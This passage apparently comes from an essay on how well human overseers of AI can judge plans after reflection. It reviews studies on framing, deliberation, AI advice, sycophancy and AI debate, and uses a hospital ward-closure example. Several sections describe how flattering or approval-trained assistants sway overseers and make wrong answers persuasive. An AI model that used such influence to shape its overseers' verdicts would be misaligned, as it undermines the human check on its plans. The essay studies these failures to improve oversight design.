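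It is uncertain whether the findings extend to AI. The cartoons showed characters with recognisable intentions, and people may not treat an AI's aims as an excuse in the same way. Someone who believes machines have no intentions might judge an AI by its results, however long they deliberate. Philippsen and colleagues' experiments used programmed partners, but participants took them for people, so the results don't show how people judge AI.

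### When the overseer gains by approving

Some overseers have a stake in the verdict. A manager may earn a bonus if the night ward closes, or work for a company that sells the AI whose plans need approval. Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) show in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences* that reflection can work differently for people with a stake and people without one.

One experiment put 240 participants in France into groups of five and assigned each a position at random. Each participant privately ranked seven ways of dividing money within the group. The most unequal division gave the five members €26.50, €16, €11, €5 and €1.50, and the most equal gave them €11 each. Full equality therefore cost the richest member €15.50 and the second richest €5. The middle member got €11 under every division, and so judged only what the others should have.

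Most groups then discussed the options for ten minutes in a written chat. In the remaining groups, members learned how many people had preferred each option and spent ten minutes writing alone about the arguments for and against. Everyone then ranked the options again, first for the same group and then for a new group in which they held the same position. The researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1. A ranking that ran from the most unequal division to the most equal scored 0, and the reverse order scored 1.

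| Member and type of reflection | Before | After, same group | After, new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake, chat (35 people) | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| No stake, alone (13) | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Loses from equality, chat (70) | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Loses from equality, alone (26) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Members without a stake moved towards equality after a chat and stayed there when the group changed. They also moved after writing alone, but there were only 13 of them, and they had seen other people's choices. The larger experiment on spectators found no effect of solitary reflection, so the result for writing alone needs repeating. The two experiments may still agree about discussion, because equal shares were also best for the poorest member in Ferreira and colleagues' groups, and a move towards equality could reflect concern for that person.

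Members who stood to lose money behaved differently. Ten minutes of writing about the arguments left their rankings almost unchanged. The chat made them much more willing to give up money, but most of that change disappeared when they had to decide for strangers. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the part that disappeared to a sense of belonging to the group. They acknowledge that people may instead need to be persuaded again, for each new group, that equality is fair.

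The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that private reflection makes people with a stake in the outcome more selfish. This experiment could hardly have detected that effect, because 77% of the richer members who reflected alone had already ranked the options in exactly the order that paid them most. The payoffs were set out in a table, so they could see what served their interest without reflecting. Few of them set that interest aside after reflecting.

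Personal earnings are only a rough model for an employer's profits. A manager might care less about the company's money than about their own, or might defend the company's interests more readily because that feels loyal. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a manager with a bonus at stake will judge impartially just by thinking longer. Talking to the ward's nurses might help more, but the effect may not last until the manager rates a plan for a ward whose staff they have never met. It would be safer to give the decision to someone whose pay does not depend on it.

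## What do hours or years of reflection add to seconds of it?

In most of the experiments so far, nobody had to think for longer than about half a minute, whereas Christiano's overseer would have a few hours. Three hours is more than a thousand times as long as the ten-second wait that researchers often treat as deliberation. Whether results from a ten-second wait predict anything about hours of reflection depends on what people do with the time.

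Some parts of reflection, such as reading the payoffs or double-checking a tempting answer, take only seconds, and more time adds nothing to them. If reflection consisted only of such steps, a few hours of it would have the same small effects as a few seconds. But other parts have hardly begun after ten seconds. Anger takes minutes or days to fade, and an overseer with an afternoon can look up facts, talk to colleagues, or notice that she judged a similar plan differently last month. A null result from a ten-second experiment is no evidence about these slower processes.

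### A minute to change one's mind

Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues (2023), in *Please Take a Minute*, tracked how people's choices changed over a full minute. Participants could give up $1 so that another person received an amount ranging from nothing to $10. They had 60 seconds for each of ten dictator games and ten prisoner's dilemmas, and could switch their choice at any time. The computer then picked one of the 60 seconds at random and paid out the choice in place at that moment. If the participant had not yet chosen by then, both people got nothing. This gave participants a reason to answer at once and to switch as soon as they changed their minds.

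Participants made their first choices after about five seconds. In any given game, between 15% and 23% changed their minds, settling on their last choice after about 25 seconds. Whether giving rose or fell depended on how much good the dollar did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the published regression implies that giving fell by about six percentage points over the minute when the dollar was lost and by about four when it doubled, but rose by about six when it grew tenfold. In the dictator game, giving fell by about three points when the dollar was lost and rose by eight when it grew tenfold. Doubling is the usual rate in research on intuitive cooperation, so an experimenter who tested only that rate would conclude that thinking makes people selfish.

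Random first answers could produce a similar pattern by making early choices less sensitive to the amounts, but first choices were already far from random. About 15% of people gave when giving was wasteful, and over 60% did when it was most efficient. In the appendix to a later version, Kessler and colleagues dropped everyone whose first choices did not become more generous as giving became more efficient, and the pattern remained. They also had some participants move money between two accounts of their own, which takes the same arithmetic but no generosity. Participants who changed their minds there had settled after about 12 seconds, compared with 21 seconds when the money went to someone else, so people seem to have spent the extra time on something other than arithmetic.

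An overseer who changed in this way would distinguish more sharply between a ward closure that funds many operations and one that funds few, which could change what an approval-directed agent chooses. A longer wait may add little. Kessler and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Andersen and others in which giving people a day to deliberate had no effect on their generosity.

### Ten minutes and a day

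Longer pauses matter more when people are angry. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play the ultimatum game over €10. Half of the responders accepted or rejected the offer immediately, then filled in a questionnaire. The others saw the offer, filled in the questionnaire, and decided about ten minutes later.

| Offer | Accepted at once | Accepted after ten minutes |
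|---|---|---|
| €1 | 0% | 66% |
| €2 | 16% | 75% |

These differences are very large for this literature, but they come from very few people. Each condition had only 42 responders, and only some of them received offers this low. One acceptance in six offers would give a rate of about 16%.

The responders were also probably not deliberating. Some answered questions about things like their favourite colour, while others solved intelligence-test problems or gave their opinions on social justice, and the choice of questionnaire made no detectable difference. If ten minutes of intelligence-test problems works as well as ten minutes of thinking about justice, the most likely explanation is that people calmed down.

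Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, tested a full day's delay online with 1,250 people. Responders were offered two euros out of ten and answered immediately. Only after answering did they learn that an email 24 hours later would let them change their answer. Some played for cash, and others for lottery tickets, each with a small chance of winning €500.

| Payment | Rejected at first | Rejected a day later | Changed to accepting | Changed to rejecting |
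|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash (94 people) | 42.6% | 39.4% | 9 | 6 |
| Lottery tickets (112 people) | 27.7% | 20.5% | 11 | 3 |

Across both groups, rejections fell by about five points, compared with around 60 in Maastricht. Oechssler and colleagues concluded that cooling off works when the stakes feel high, because the fall in the lottery group was statistically significant (p = 0.029). That p-value comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.057. The difference between the two groups is also too small to be sure that the lottery mattered.

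Part of the gap may arise because the Maastricht responders had not yet given an answer when their ten minutes began, whereas the online responders had. Oechssler and colleagues accept that some online responders may have been reluctant to contradict their earlier answer. If so, an overseer who has to wait before giving any rating may use the wait better than one who rates a plan immediately and reviews the rating the next day.

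More time did not make people more likely to revise their choices.

| Experiment | Time available for second thoughts | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bago and colleagues, games about money | unlimited, but usually seconds | 17% |
| Kessler and colleagues, giving | one minute | 15% to 23% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, unfair offers | one day | 14% |

The comparison is rough because the games differ and because Oechssler and colleagues counted the 7% of responders who never came back as unchanged. Still, deciding whether to accept two euros doesn't take a day, and most people had probably stopped thinking about it within the hour. These experiments gave people more time but nothing new to consider. An overseer with a 40-page plan has plenty to consider, so we may not be able to infer much about her from the flat figures in the table.

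Anger could matter to oversight when the AI has broken a rule or misled the person who rates it. Philippsen and colleagues found that a 30-second pause made people punish defectors more. A longer pause might even have the opposite effect, because people may need only half a minute to remember why the conduct was unfair but may stop caring about it after a night's sleep.

### Do years of practice remove arbitrary influences?

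We might hope that reflection removes influences nobody would defend, such as the order in which an overseer reads two plans. Professional philosophers should be the best case for this, since many have thought about moral dilemmas for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields.

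Participants rated two trolley-type cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as the neutral point. One was the familiar switch case. In the other, the agent either pushed a hiker into the path of a runaway boxcar or pulled a lever that dropped a person in front of it. Half of the participants received instructions to reflect, which asked them to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds. The instructions raised the median time on the first case from 49 to 98 seconds.

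People gave the switch an average rating of 3.2, which is mildly good, when they saw it first, and 4.2, which is mildly bad, when they had just judged the push or the drop. The standardised shift was 0.62, about ten times the average effect of thinking more in the 2024 meta-analysis of sacrificial dilemmas. Philosophers were no less susceptible to the order than other academics, and people who reflected were no less susceptible than people who did not. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equally good or bad when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. That 30-point shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, though perhaps only by chance.

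Judgments of the switch case shifted with order much more than judgments of the push or the drop. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) argue that this pattern is general and that order affects only judgments of actions people normally find acceptable. If so, overseers who had just rated an outrageous proposal would judge an ordinary one more harshly.

Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody intervenes. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Both save 200 on average. Some participants instead read the same options described by the number of people who would die.

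| Group | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

These figures combine the disease scenario with a similar one about a nuclear accident. The instructions to reflect again made no detectable difference to the size of the effect, nor did familiarity with framing research. The samples were large enough to detect a fairly modest reduction.

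People who received the instructions to reflect judged the push and the drop more harshly, and 39% of them rated their two cases equally, compared with 54% of the rest. This goes against Greene's prediction that deliberation makes people more accepting of such harm. The arbitrary influence of order was just as strong among those told to reflect as among the rest.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss a suggestion by David Mandel that readers treat the numbers as minimums, taking "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the wording is not arbitrary, and choosing differently makes sense. But the effect shrank when people had just read a similar scenario in the opposite wording, which Mandel's suggestion does not predict. Experts on framing should also know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

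A better objection is that philosophers reflect by comparing a case with many others and revising their views when critics find a flaw, which they cannot do in 98 seconds. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the use of thought experiments partly by arguing that expertise with them requires considering the cases in the right way, which a survey may not allow. The experiment does not show what a philosopher would conclude after a month's work on the switch case, but it does show that years of earlier reflection gave little protection when people faced a new question, even if they said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Overseers would often be in that position, with long experience but only a few minutes to judge each new plan.

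Later evidence is slightly more favorable to the experts. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five biases in moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, diverting a shark saves five swimmers but kills a fisherman. Describing the result as five people saved rather than one person killed significantly affected only laypeople, and Wiegmann conceded that even this effect would not remain significant after correcting for testing several biases. The disease wording still influenced philosophers. Across all five cases, the framing effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

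Changing what overseers see is probably more reliable than asking them to think harder. A designer can randomise the order of the plans, so order effects cancel out across many overseers, and can describe each plan by both the lives saved and the lives lost. After seeing both wordings, people in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study moved closer to an even split between the two programmes. Showing both wordings stops whoever wrote the plan from deciding the verdict through word choice, though it doesn't show which programme is right.

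### When arguments change minds

In the experiments with delays, people thought alone, using only what they already knew. A university class lasts hours and gives students new arguments and people to discuss them with. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Both groups also received links to optional videos.

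About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained the campus meal receipts of 495 students. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, there was no sign of a rebound during the two months of data.

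The result is more convincing because the researchers had disagreed about what would happen. Singer, a prominent advocate of vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because philosophy professors condemn meat more often than other professors but report eating about as much of it. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) again found a reduction in a follow-up with 730 students.

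The cause of the change is less clear. The video for the meat group contained footage from factory farms, and every teaching assistant who led a discussion of meat was a vegetarian, which some of them told their students. The students may have responded to the argument, to the footage or to a teacher they liked. The reading was also one-sided, although the discussions covered objections. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the topic because most philosophers who write about it agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better, so good reflection should move students in only one direction. Few questions about AI plans have that level of expert agreement. If a few hours with a reading list can move 14 people in 100, whoever chooses the list has considerable influence over what people conclude after reflection.

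Reasons alone seem to have much less effect. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then examine reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. The reasons seldom reversed a decision. Few participants changed their minds in an Iranian study with a similar design, Ahmadi's *اثرناپذیري تصمیم هاي اخلاقی از دلیل هاي منطقی* (roughly, "the imperviousness of moral decisions to logical reasons"). They thought better of the reasons that supported their first choice than of the reasons against it, which may help explain why.

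These findings are compatible with the classroom results. A difference of 14 points means that the class changed the opinion of only about one student in seven. The students were also easier to persuade, because Schwitzgebel and colleagues picked a subject on which they expected opinions to be unstable, and nobody had asked the students to commit to a view first. By contrast, people who face a dilemma that sets one life against five may already have thought of most of the listed reasons when they chose.

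The reluctance to revise raises a concern for oversight. An overseer who forms a view on page 1 of the plan may spend the next three hours of deliberation finding fault with the reasons against that view. She would grow more confident without changing her verdict. Asking her to study the plan before she takes a position would help only if she can hold off that long.

How people think may matter as much as how long they think. *Wise deliberation sustains cooperation*, from a team led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, examined habits such as admitting the limits of one's knowledge and looking for a compromise between viewpoints. TherapyToronto reports that, in three studies with over 1,000 people, the effect of thinking time on cooperation depended on whether people reasoned this way. But people who habitually reason this way may differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show that an overseer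 could learn the habit from instructions.

### Judging from behind a veil

People can also use the time to work through a structured exercise. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they would occupy in it. In the footbridge case, this means imagining that they are equally likely to be any of the six people in danger. Their chance of dying is then one in six if someone pushes the stranger and five in six if nobody does. A person who at first refuses to push may accept it after seeing the problem this way.

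The exercise removes one kind of bias, because nobody can favour their own position without knowing what it is, but it does not settle the answer. In the invented example from the research on spectators, three people could receive either 40, 50 and 60, or 20, 70 and 100. Someone behind the veil who wants the best average will choose the second division, which averages about 63 instead of 50. Someone who mainly fears ending up last will choose the first, where the worst-off person gets 40 instead of 20. Rawls argued for protecting the worst-off. Two overseers could therefore complete the exercise honestly and disagree as much as before, though neither would be serving their own interests.

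*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* takes up the philosopher Iason Gabriel's proposal to use the veil to choose general principles for governing AI, rather than to decide single cases. One advantage is that the public can understand and criticise a principle more easily than many individual choices. The exercise might also make hard verdicts easier to accept. *COVID-19 double jeopardy*, a paper on rationing medical care, cites research in which observers distrusted people who defended a difficult trade-off on utilitarian grounds, but were more accepting when they could consider the trade-off from behind the veil. Acceptance is useful to a hospital that has to explain its decisions, but people can also accept bad decisions.

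People find it hard to set aside something they know. The manager whose bonus depends on closing the ward may do the exercise sincerely and still have the bonus in mind. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explores hiding information that could bias a decision instead. A designer could remove the hospital's name from the plan, so that an overseer can't tell whether the ward is in her own hospital. This takes no extra thinking time and would work on people who don't know they are biased.

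### Agreement among overseers

Long reflection usually involves other people, and discussion can increase agreement within groups while widening the gap between them. Like-minded people tend to become more extreme after they talk, which psychologists call group polarisation. Suppose the members of one panel lean against closing the ward, with an average rating of 0.4, and each has a different reason. By the end of their meeting, every member has heard all of the reasons against and hardly any in favour, so the average may fall to 0.2. A second panel that starts at 0.6 may likewise rise to 0.8. The members of each panel now agree more with each other, but the gap between the panels has grown from 0.2 to 0.6.

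In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, members without a stake favoured equality even more strongly after the chat. Polarisation could explain this, but so could good arguments. Polarisation cannot explain why the richer members also moved towards equality, because they were talking to people who disagreed with them. A designer who wants discussion to bring opinions together should therefore put people who disagree on the same panel.

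A panel can agree and still be wrong. Suppose five overseers have to judge whether the savings in the plan are real, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. If they vote without talking, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If they talk and everybody defers to the first speaker, the panel is right only 60% of the time. But if any overseer who is right can prove it to the others, for example by showing them an error in the figures, the panel is wrong only when all five start out wrong, so it is right about 99% of the time. The panel ends up unanimous in both cases where the overseers talk, so an outsider who sees only the agreement can't tell whether they deferred to the first speaker or were shown proof.

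It is much harder to show that closing the ward would be wrong than to show that a budget contains an error. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that people reason better in argument with others than alone. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, they treat morality as a new challenge to this view and consider the possibility that even sound arguments fail to change people's minds on moral questions. If so, panel members who come to agree may have yielded to other members' confidence or seniority.

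People can also agree because the same influence acts on all of them. If nine philosophers voted on the disease problem and chose the gamble at the same rates as those in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the majority would pick it about 98% of the time after reading how many would die, and about 13% of the time after reading how many would be saved. Each panel would look decisive, and a larger panel would look more so, because voting cancels individual quirks but not a shared bias. A designer could detect the bias by giving two separate panels the same plan in different words and comparing their verdicts.

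## Does help from an AI improve a person's judgment or replace it?

An AI assistant that every member of a panel consults is another influence they all share. Christiano's hypothetical overseer may have such assistants, so it matters whether their help makes people judge better or leads them to defer to the assistants. That depends partly on the form of the help. An assistant can give advice, such as its own verdict on whether to close the hospital's night ward. It can offer a critique, such as that the plan counts the same savings twice, or two assistants can debate the plan from opposite sides. An assistant can also ask questions, such as where patients who fall ill at 3 a.m. would go, and leave the overseer to answer them.

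Advice changes people's verdicts much more than extra thinking time does, even when the advice is bad. Debate has done better in a trial on questions of fact. There is less evidence on questioning, and most of it is indirect.

### Advice about a trolley

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early test. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied only the wording, but some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed one of the six to each of 1,851 US residents, who then judged either the switch case or the footbridge case. Some participants read that the answer came from an AI chatbot, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

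In both cases, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to call it right. In the footbridge case, most people agreed with whichever advice they had read. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without advice, but the judgments they said they would have made also depended heavily on which advice they had read.

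A majority can flip even if most people ignore the advice. Suppose that a share q of people would approve the sacrifice unaided, and that a share w adopt whatever verdict they read. Approval is then

(1 − w)q + w after advice in favour, and (1 − w)q after advice against.

If q is 20% and w is 40%, approval is 52% among people advised to approve and 12% among people advised to reject. If a coin toss decided which advice each person read, average approval would still rise from 20% to 32%, because the people who follow the advice would approve half the time.

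The experiment has two weaknesses. Everyone received advice, so we can't tell whether the arguments in favour raised approval or the arguments against lowered it. The analysis also included only the 767 people (41%) who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. The researchers had planned this exclusion, but it resembles excluding late players from the cooperation experiments. People who skimmed the advice probably ignored it and forgot it, so dropping them exaggerates its effect. If the advice had no influence on the people left out, a 40-point gap among the rest would be about 17 points among everyone. That would still be more than three times the largest plausible effect of thinking longer about a sacrifice.

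*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed this up in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced them about as much as an expert's did. The advice did not readily change some decisions, particularly those that rest on negative emotions, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People who were especially afraid of being wrong were more easily swayed by both kinds of adviser, but this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. In a hospital, the overseers who most fear being wrong, who may also be the most conscientious, might therefore rely most on the assistant.

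### Copying an answer that takes seconds to check

Trolley cases have no agreed answer, so someone who follows advice about them may have found the argument convincing. Following advice is harder to defend when the advice is wrong and easy to check. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test and could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to give some right answers and some wrong ones.

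If people do worse with an AI assistant's wrong answers than they would with no help, this suggests they have stopped checking what it tells them. Someone who can solve half of a set of problems alone should still solve half when the assistant is wrong, provided she checks its answers. If she copies them, she will get none right. Shaw and Nave found that the assistant raised accuracy when it was right and lowered it below the unaided level when it was wrong. They call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or deliberation.

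They also propose that AI has become a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary, they claim this system influences today's decisions as much as the other two. The experiments don't require so strong a claim, since people have always copied answers from friends and reference books. But the finding is a problem for anyone who measures reflection by time spent. An overseer who spends an hour on the ward plan with an assistant may think less for herself than one who spends ten minutes on it alone.

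Bat-and-ball problems make users look worse than they should in one respect. A person who has found an assistant reliable on hundreds of earlier questions has good reason to stop checking it, just as people stop checking a calculator. Copying its answer is a mistake only if the assistant is less reliable than the user believes, or if the user was asked in order to get a second opinion. An overseer is always asked for a second opinion, because the designers don't yet trust the AI's verdict. If she copies an assistant, they receive an AI's verdict presented as hers.

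### An assistant that takes the user's side

Advice can also fail by telling people what they already think, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who talked to a flattering model about a conflict with people who talked to a less flattering one. The flattered group were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also trusted their model more, rated its responses higher, and said they were more likely to use it again.

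A possible reason is that people who consulted the flattering model spent the conversation thinking about their own side. In an exploratory analysis, that model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to raise that person's point of view. This resembles Philippsen and colleagues' finding that people punished differently when they had to think about profit instead of fairness. In both cases, what people thought about seems to have mattered. But this explanation for the flattering model is only plausible, because nobody varied its mentions of the other person separately from its praise.

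If the manager whose bonus depends on closing the ward tells a flattering assistant that the closure seems sensible, it may give her more reasons to close the ward and never mention the nurses. She would end up more confident but no better informed. She would probably also recommend that the hospital keep the assistant, since users preferred the model that served them worse. A hospital that chooses its overseers' tools by asking the overseers which ones they like is therefore likely to choose badly.

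### Which way does the adviser lean?

If people adopt an assistant's verdicts, they also adopt its moral leanings. In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the responses of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models sometimes gave advice and sometimes answered as if they were participants.

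The models were more altruistic than the people when the choice was between self-interest and the common good. In moral dilemmas, they had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. Cheung and colleagues replicated this in a preregistered second study with 490 people, and also found that all the models except GPT-4o, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. A model with this bias would favour keeping a hospital ward open if asked whether to close it, but closing it if asked whether to keep it open. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more naturalistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

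The models in that study are several generations old, and the size of the biases may well have changed. Any model's leaning is also hard to determine. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral answers could shift when the options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold. This criticism applies more to the claim that models are altruistic or prefer inaction than to the bias towards "no", which is itself an effect of wording. However, Cheung and colleagues did find the preference for inaction in two separate studies.

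Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models that reason before answering with ordinary ones in six economic games, some about cooperating and some about paying to punish. The reasoning models cooperated and punished less. Li and Shirado, who took their title from the 2012 article on intuitive cooperation, present the result as a parallel to human behaviour, but note that researchers still dispute what the human finding means.

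The parallel between people and reasoning models is weak. Time pressure and similar methods barely change how much people cooperate on average, and a 30-second pause led people to punish defectors more, whereas reasoning models punish less. The models seem to behave the way the 2012 paper said people do, though most people apparently don't behave that way. This may be because the models learned from a great deal of text in which careful analysis of a one-shot game ends with advice to defect, but the comparison can't establish this.

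Designers should therefore be careful about using a reasoning model to predict what an overseer would conclude after longer thought. The model's reasoning might lead it from a cooperative first answer to a selfish one when the overseer would have kept the cooperative answer. Pages of argument would then make a wrong prediction look like the result of careful reflection.

The effect on a user is less certain, because the models in these games made their own choices and did not advise anyone. A model that keeps its own money might still advise others to share. But if its advice resembles its play, replacing an older assistant with a reasoning model could shift the verdicts of the same group of overseers. Suppose 30% of them adopt the assistant's view of a plan that costs their own department money but benefits the rest of the hospital. If half of the others approve, overall approval is 65%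 when the assistant favours the plan and 35% when it opposes it. A software update could then change the outcome of the vote, and the minutes would not show that the update was the cause.

### One adviser or two opponents

Debate is supposed to protect the person from this kind of influence, because each debater has a reason to find flaws in the other's arguments. The best recent test with human judges is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Its 68 judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. Experts had labelled the claims after checking them against scientific articles. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the other half were sceptical of those views.

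Each judge first recorded an answer and how confident they were in it. In a debate, two copies of the model GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either of them. In the comparison condition, which researchers call consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer that was correct about half the time. The judge then gave a final answer with a written justification. Each session took about 11 minutes.

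Rahman and colleagues split the consultancy results by whether the adviser was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer. The middle two rows of this table come from combining their figures.

| Help | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser, arguing for the truth | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| One adviser, arguing for a falsehood | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |
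| One adviser, all sessions | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The single adviser in the last row had little net effect on accuracy because it raised accuracy by 22 points when it was right and cut it by more than 23 when it was wrong. Judges could barely tell whether the adviser was right. Shaw and Nave found the same pattern with reasoning problems, but here the judges had strong prior beliefs, a chance to ask questions and several minutes to think. The wrong advisers relied mainly on evidence that seemed to conflict with the truth, and rarely used flattery or emotional appeals. Training a model to win human approval can make its wrong answers even more persuasive, because the training rewards whatever convinces people.

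Debate added about seven points. Allowing for how often judges changed their answers, the 95% interval runs from roughly two to twelve, though a proper calculation would give a somewhat wider interval because each judge assessed several claims. Debate also improved judges' sense of how much they knew. Researchers measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result. Lower is better, and always claiming 50% confidence scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, so with a single adviser they would have scored better by claiming 50% confidence every time.

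Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped judges with mainstream views more than sceptics, with advantages of 15.2 and 4.7 points respectively. Those figures are the differences between final accuracy after debate and final accuracy after consultancy. Both groups gained the same amount from debate relative to their own starting accuracy.

| Judges | Debate | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 56.0% |
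| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

When a single wrong adviser opposed a correct first answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time, while sceptics did so 60.9% of the time. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts also distrust a confident chatbot. The difference could still be due to chance, since a test of whether the judges' beliefs changed the benefit of debate gave a p-value of 0.13.

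A defender of plain advice could fairly object that nobody would deploy an assistant that picks its side at random. The figures in the first table show how good an adviser would have to be. If it is right with probability r, and judges respond as they did in this experiment, their final accuracy is

83.9r + 37.4(1 − r).

This exceeds the unaided level of 61.4% once r is above about 0.52, and it matches debate once r reaches about 0.70. With an adviser that is right nine times in ten, judges would be right about 79% of the time. That is well above debate but below the adviser's own accuracy, because judges would sometimes reject its correct answers. Advice from a reliable adviser therefore beats debate. Debate is useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, which is usually the case for overseers because part of their job is to find out.

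The human judge could even be what limits accuracy. GPT-4o judged the debates about as accurately as people did, scoring 69.8%. It reached 78.5% when the researchers asked it to imitate the human judges and gave it descriptions of them, including their ages, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. For claims that experts can check, a designer who cares only about accuracy might drop the human judge.

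The effect of debate on moral verdicts is less clear. Rahman and colleagues mention earlier work in which non-expert judges reached up to 88% accuracy on difficult reading comprehension questions. The answers to those questions are in a text, so a debater can point to the passage that settles the matter. COVID-19 claims are harder to settle with a quotation, and judges reached only 70%. No passage can settle whether closing the ward would be wrong. A debate could still expose a false claim about savings or patient numbers, which might decide many real cases. But if two overseers accept the same facts and disagree about how much a small risk to patients matters, a better debate may only make each of them better at defending their position.

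### Making the overseer answer first

An assistant can also leave both the verdict and the arguments to the person. In 2020, Lara and Deckers, whom Krügel and colleagues cite, proposed that AI could serve as a Socratic assistant that helps people examine their own reasons on moral questions. In the hospital, it might ask the overseer what she thinks will happen to night patients, why she believes the savings are real, and whether she would accept the same plan for a ward her own family uses.

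The closest evidence on the benefits and the time required comes from an experiment without AI. Isler and Yilmaz found that people who had to justify each answer in writing reasoned better but took about four times as long. A model that prompts people for a reason after each rating would impose much the same task. It could also prompt them again when an answer is vague, which a blank box on a form can't do. It is still unknown whether these follow-up prompts would add anything beyond the writing itself.

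An assistant's questions also steer the overseer's attention. An assistant that asks only about money would probably draw attention away from patients, as a form that opens with the budget might. A flattering assistant could draw attention away from the opposing view by never asking about it. Socratic help is therefore still influenced by the assistant's leanings, but the overseer can read the list of questions in advance and see what is missing, which is much harder to do with a fluent page of advice.

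A simpler design makes people commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. Having already worked through the plan, they should have something to compare the advice with and notice any disagreement that needs explaining. Without this step, the assistant's answer may shape how they read the plan from the start.

The COVID-19 trial shows that recording an initial answer gives judges limited protection against wrong advice. Judges gave up the correct answer in about half of the 140 sessions in which they started out right and an adviser then argued for the wrong answer. Less confident judges were easier to sway. Those who began with less than 40% confidence in a correct answer gave it up 41% of the time after hearing one adviser, compared with 12% after a debate. Because every judge answered before hearing advice, the trial can't show how many more would have given up a correct answer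 if they had not first committed to it.

People who commit to a first answer may defend it merely because they gave it. For example, an overseer who has typed 0.3 beside the ward plan may treat a sound criticism from the assistant as an attack. Designers could reduce this defensiveness by keeping the first answer private, or by asking for a list of the considerations that matter instead of a number.

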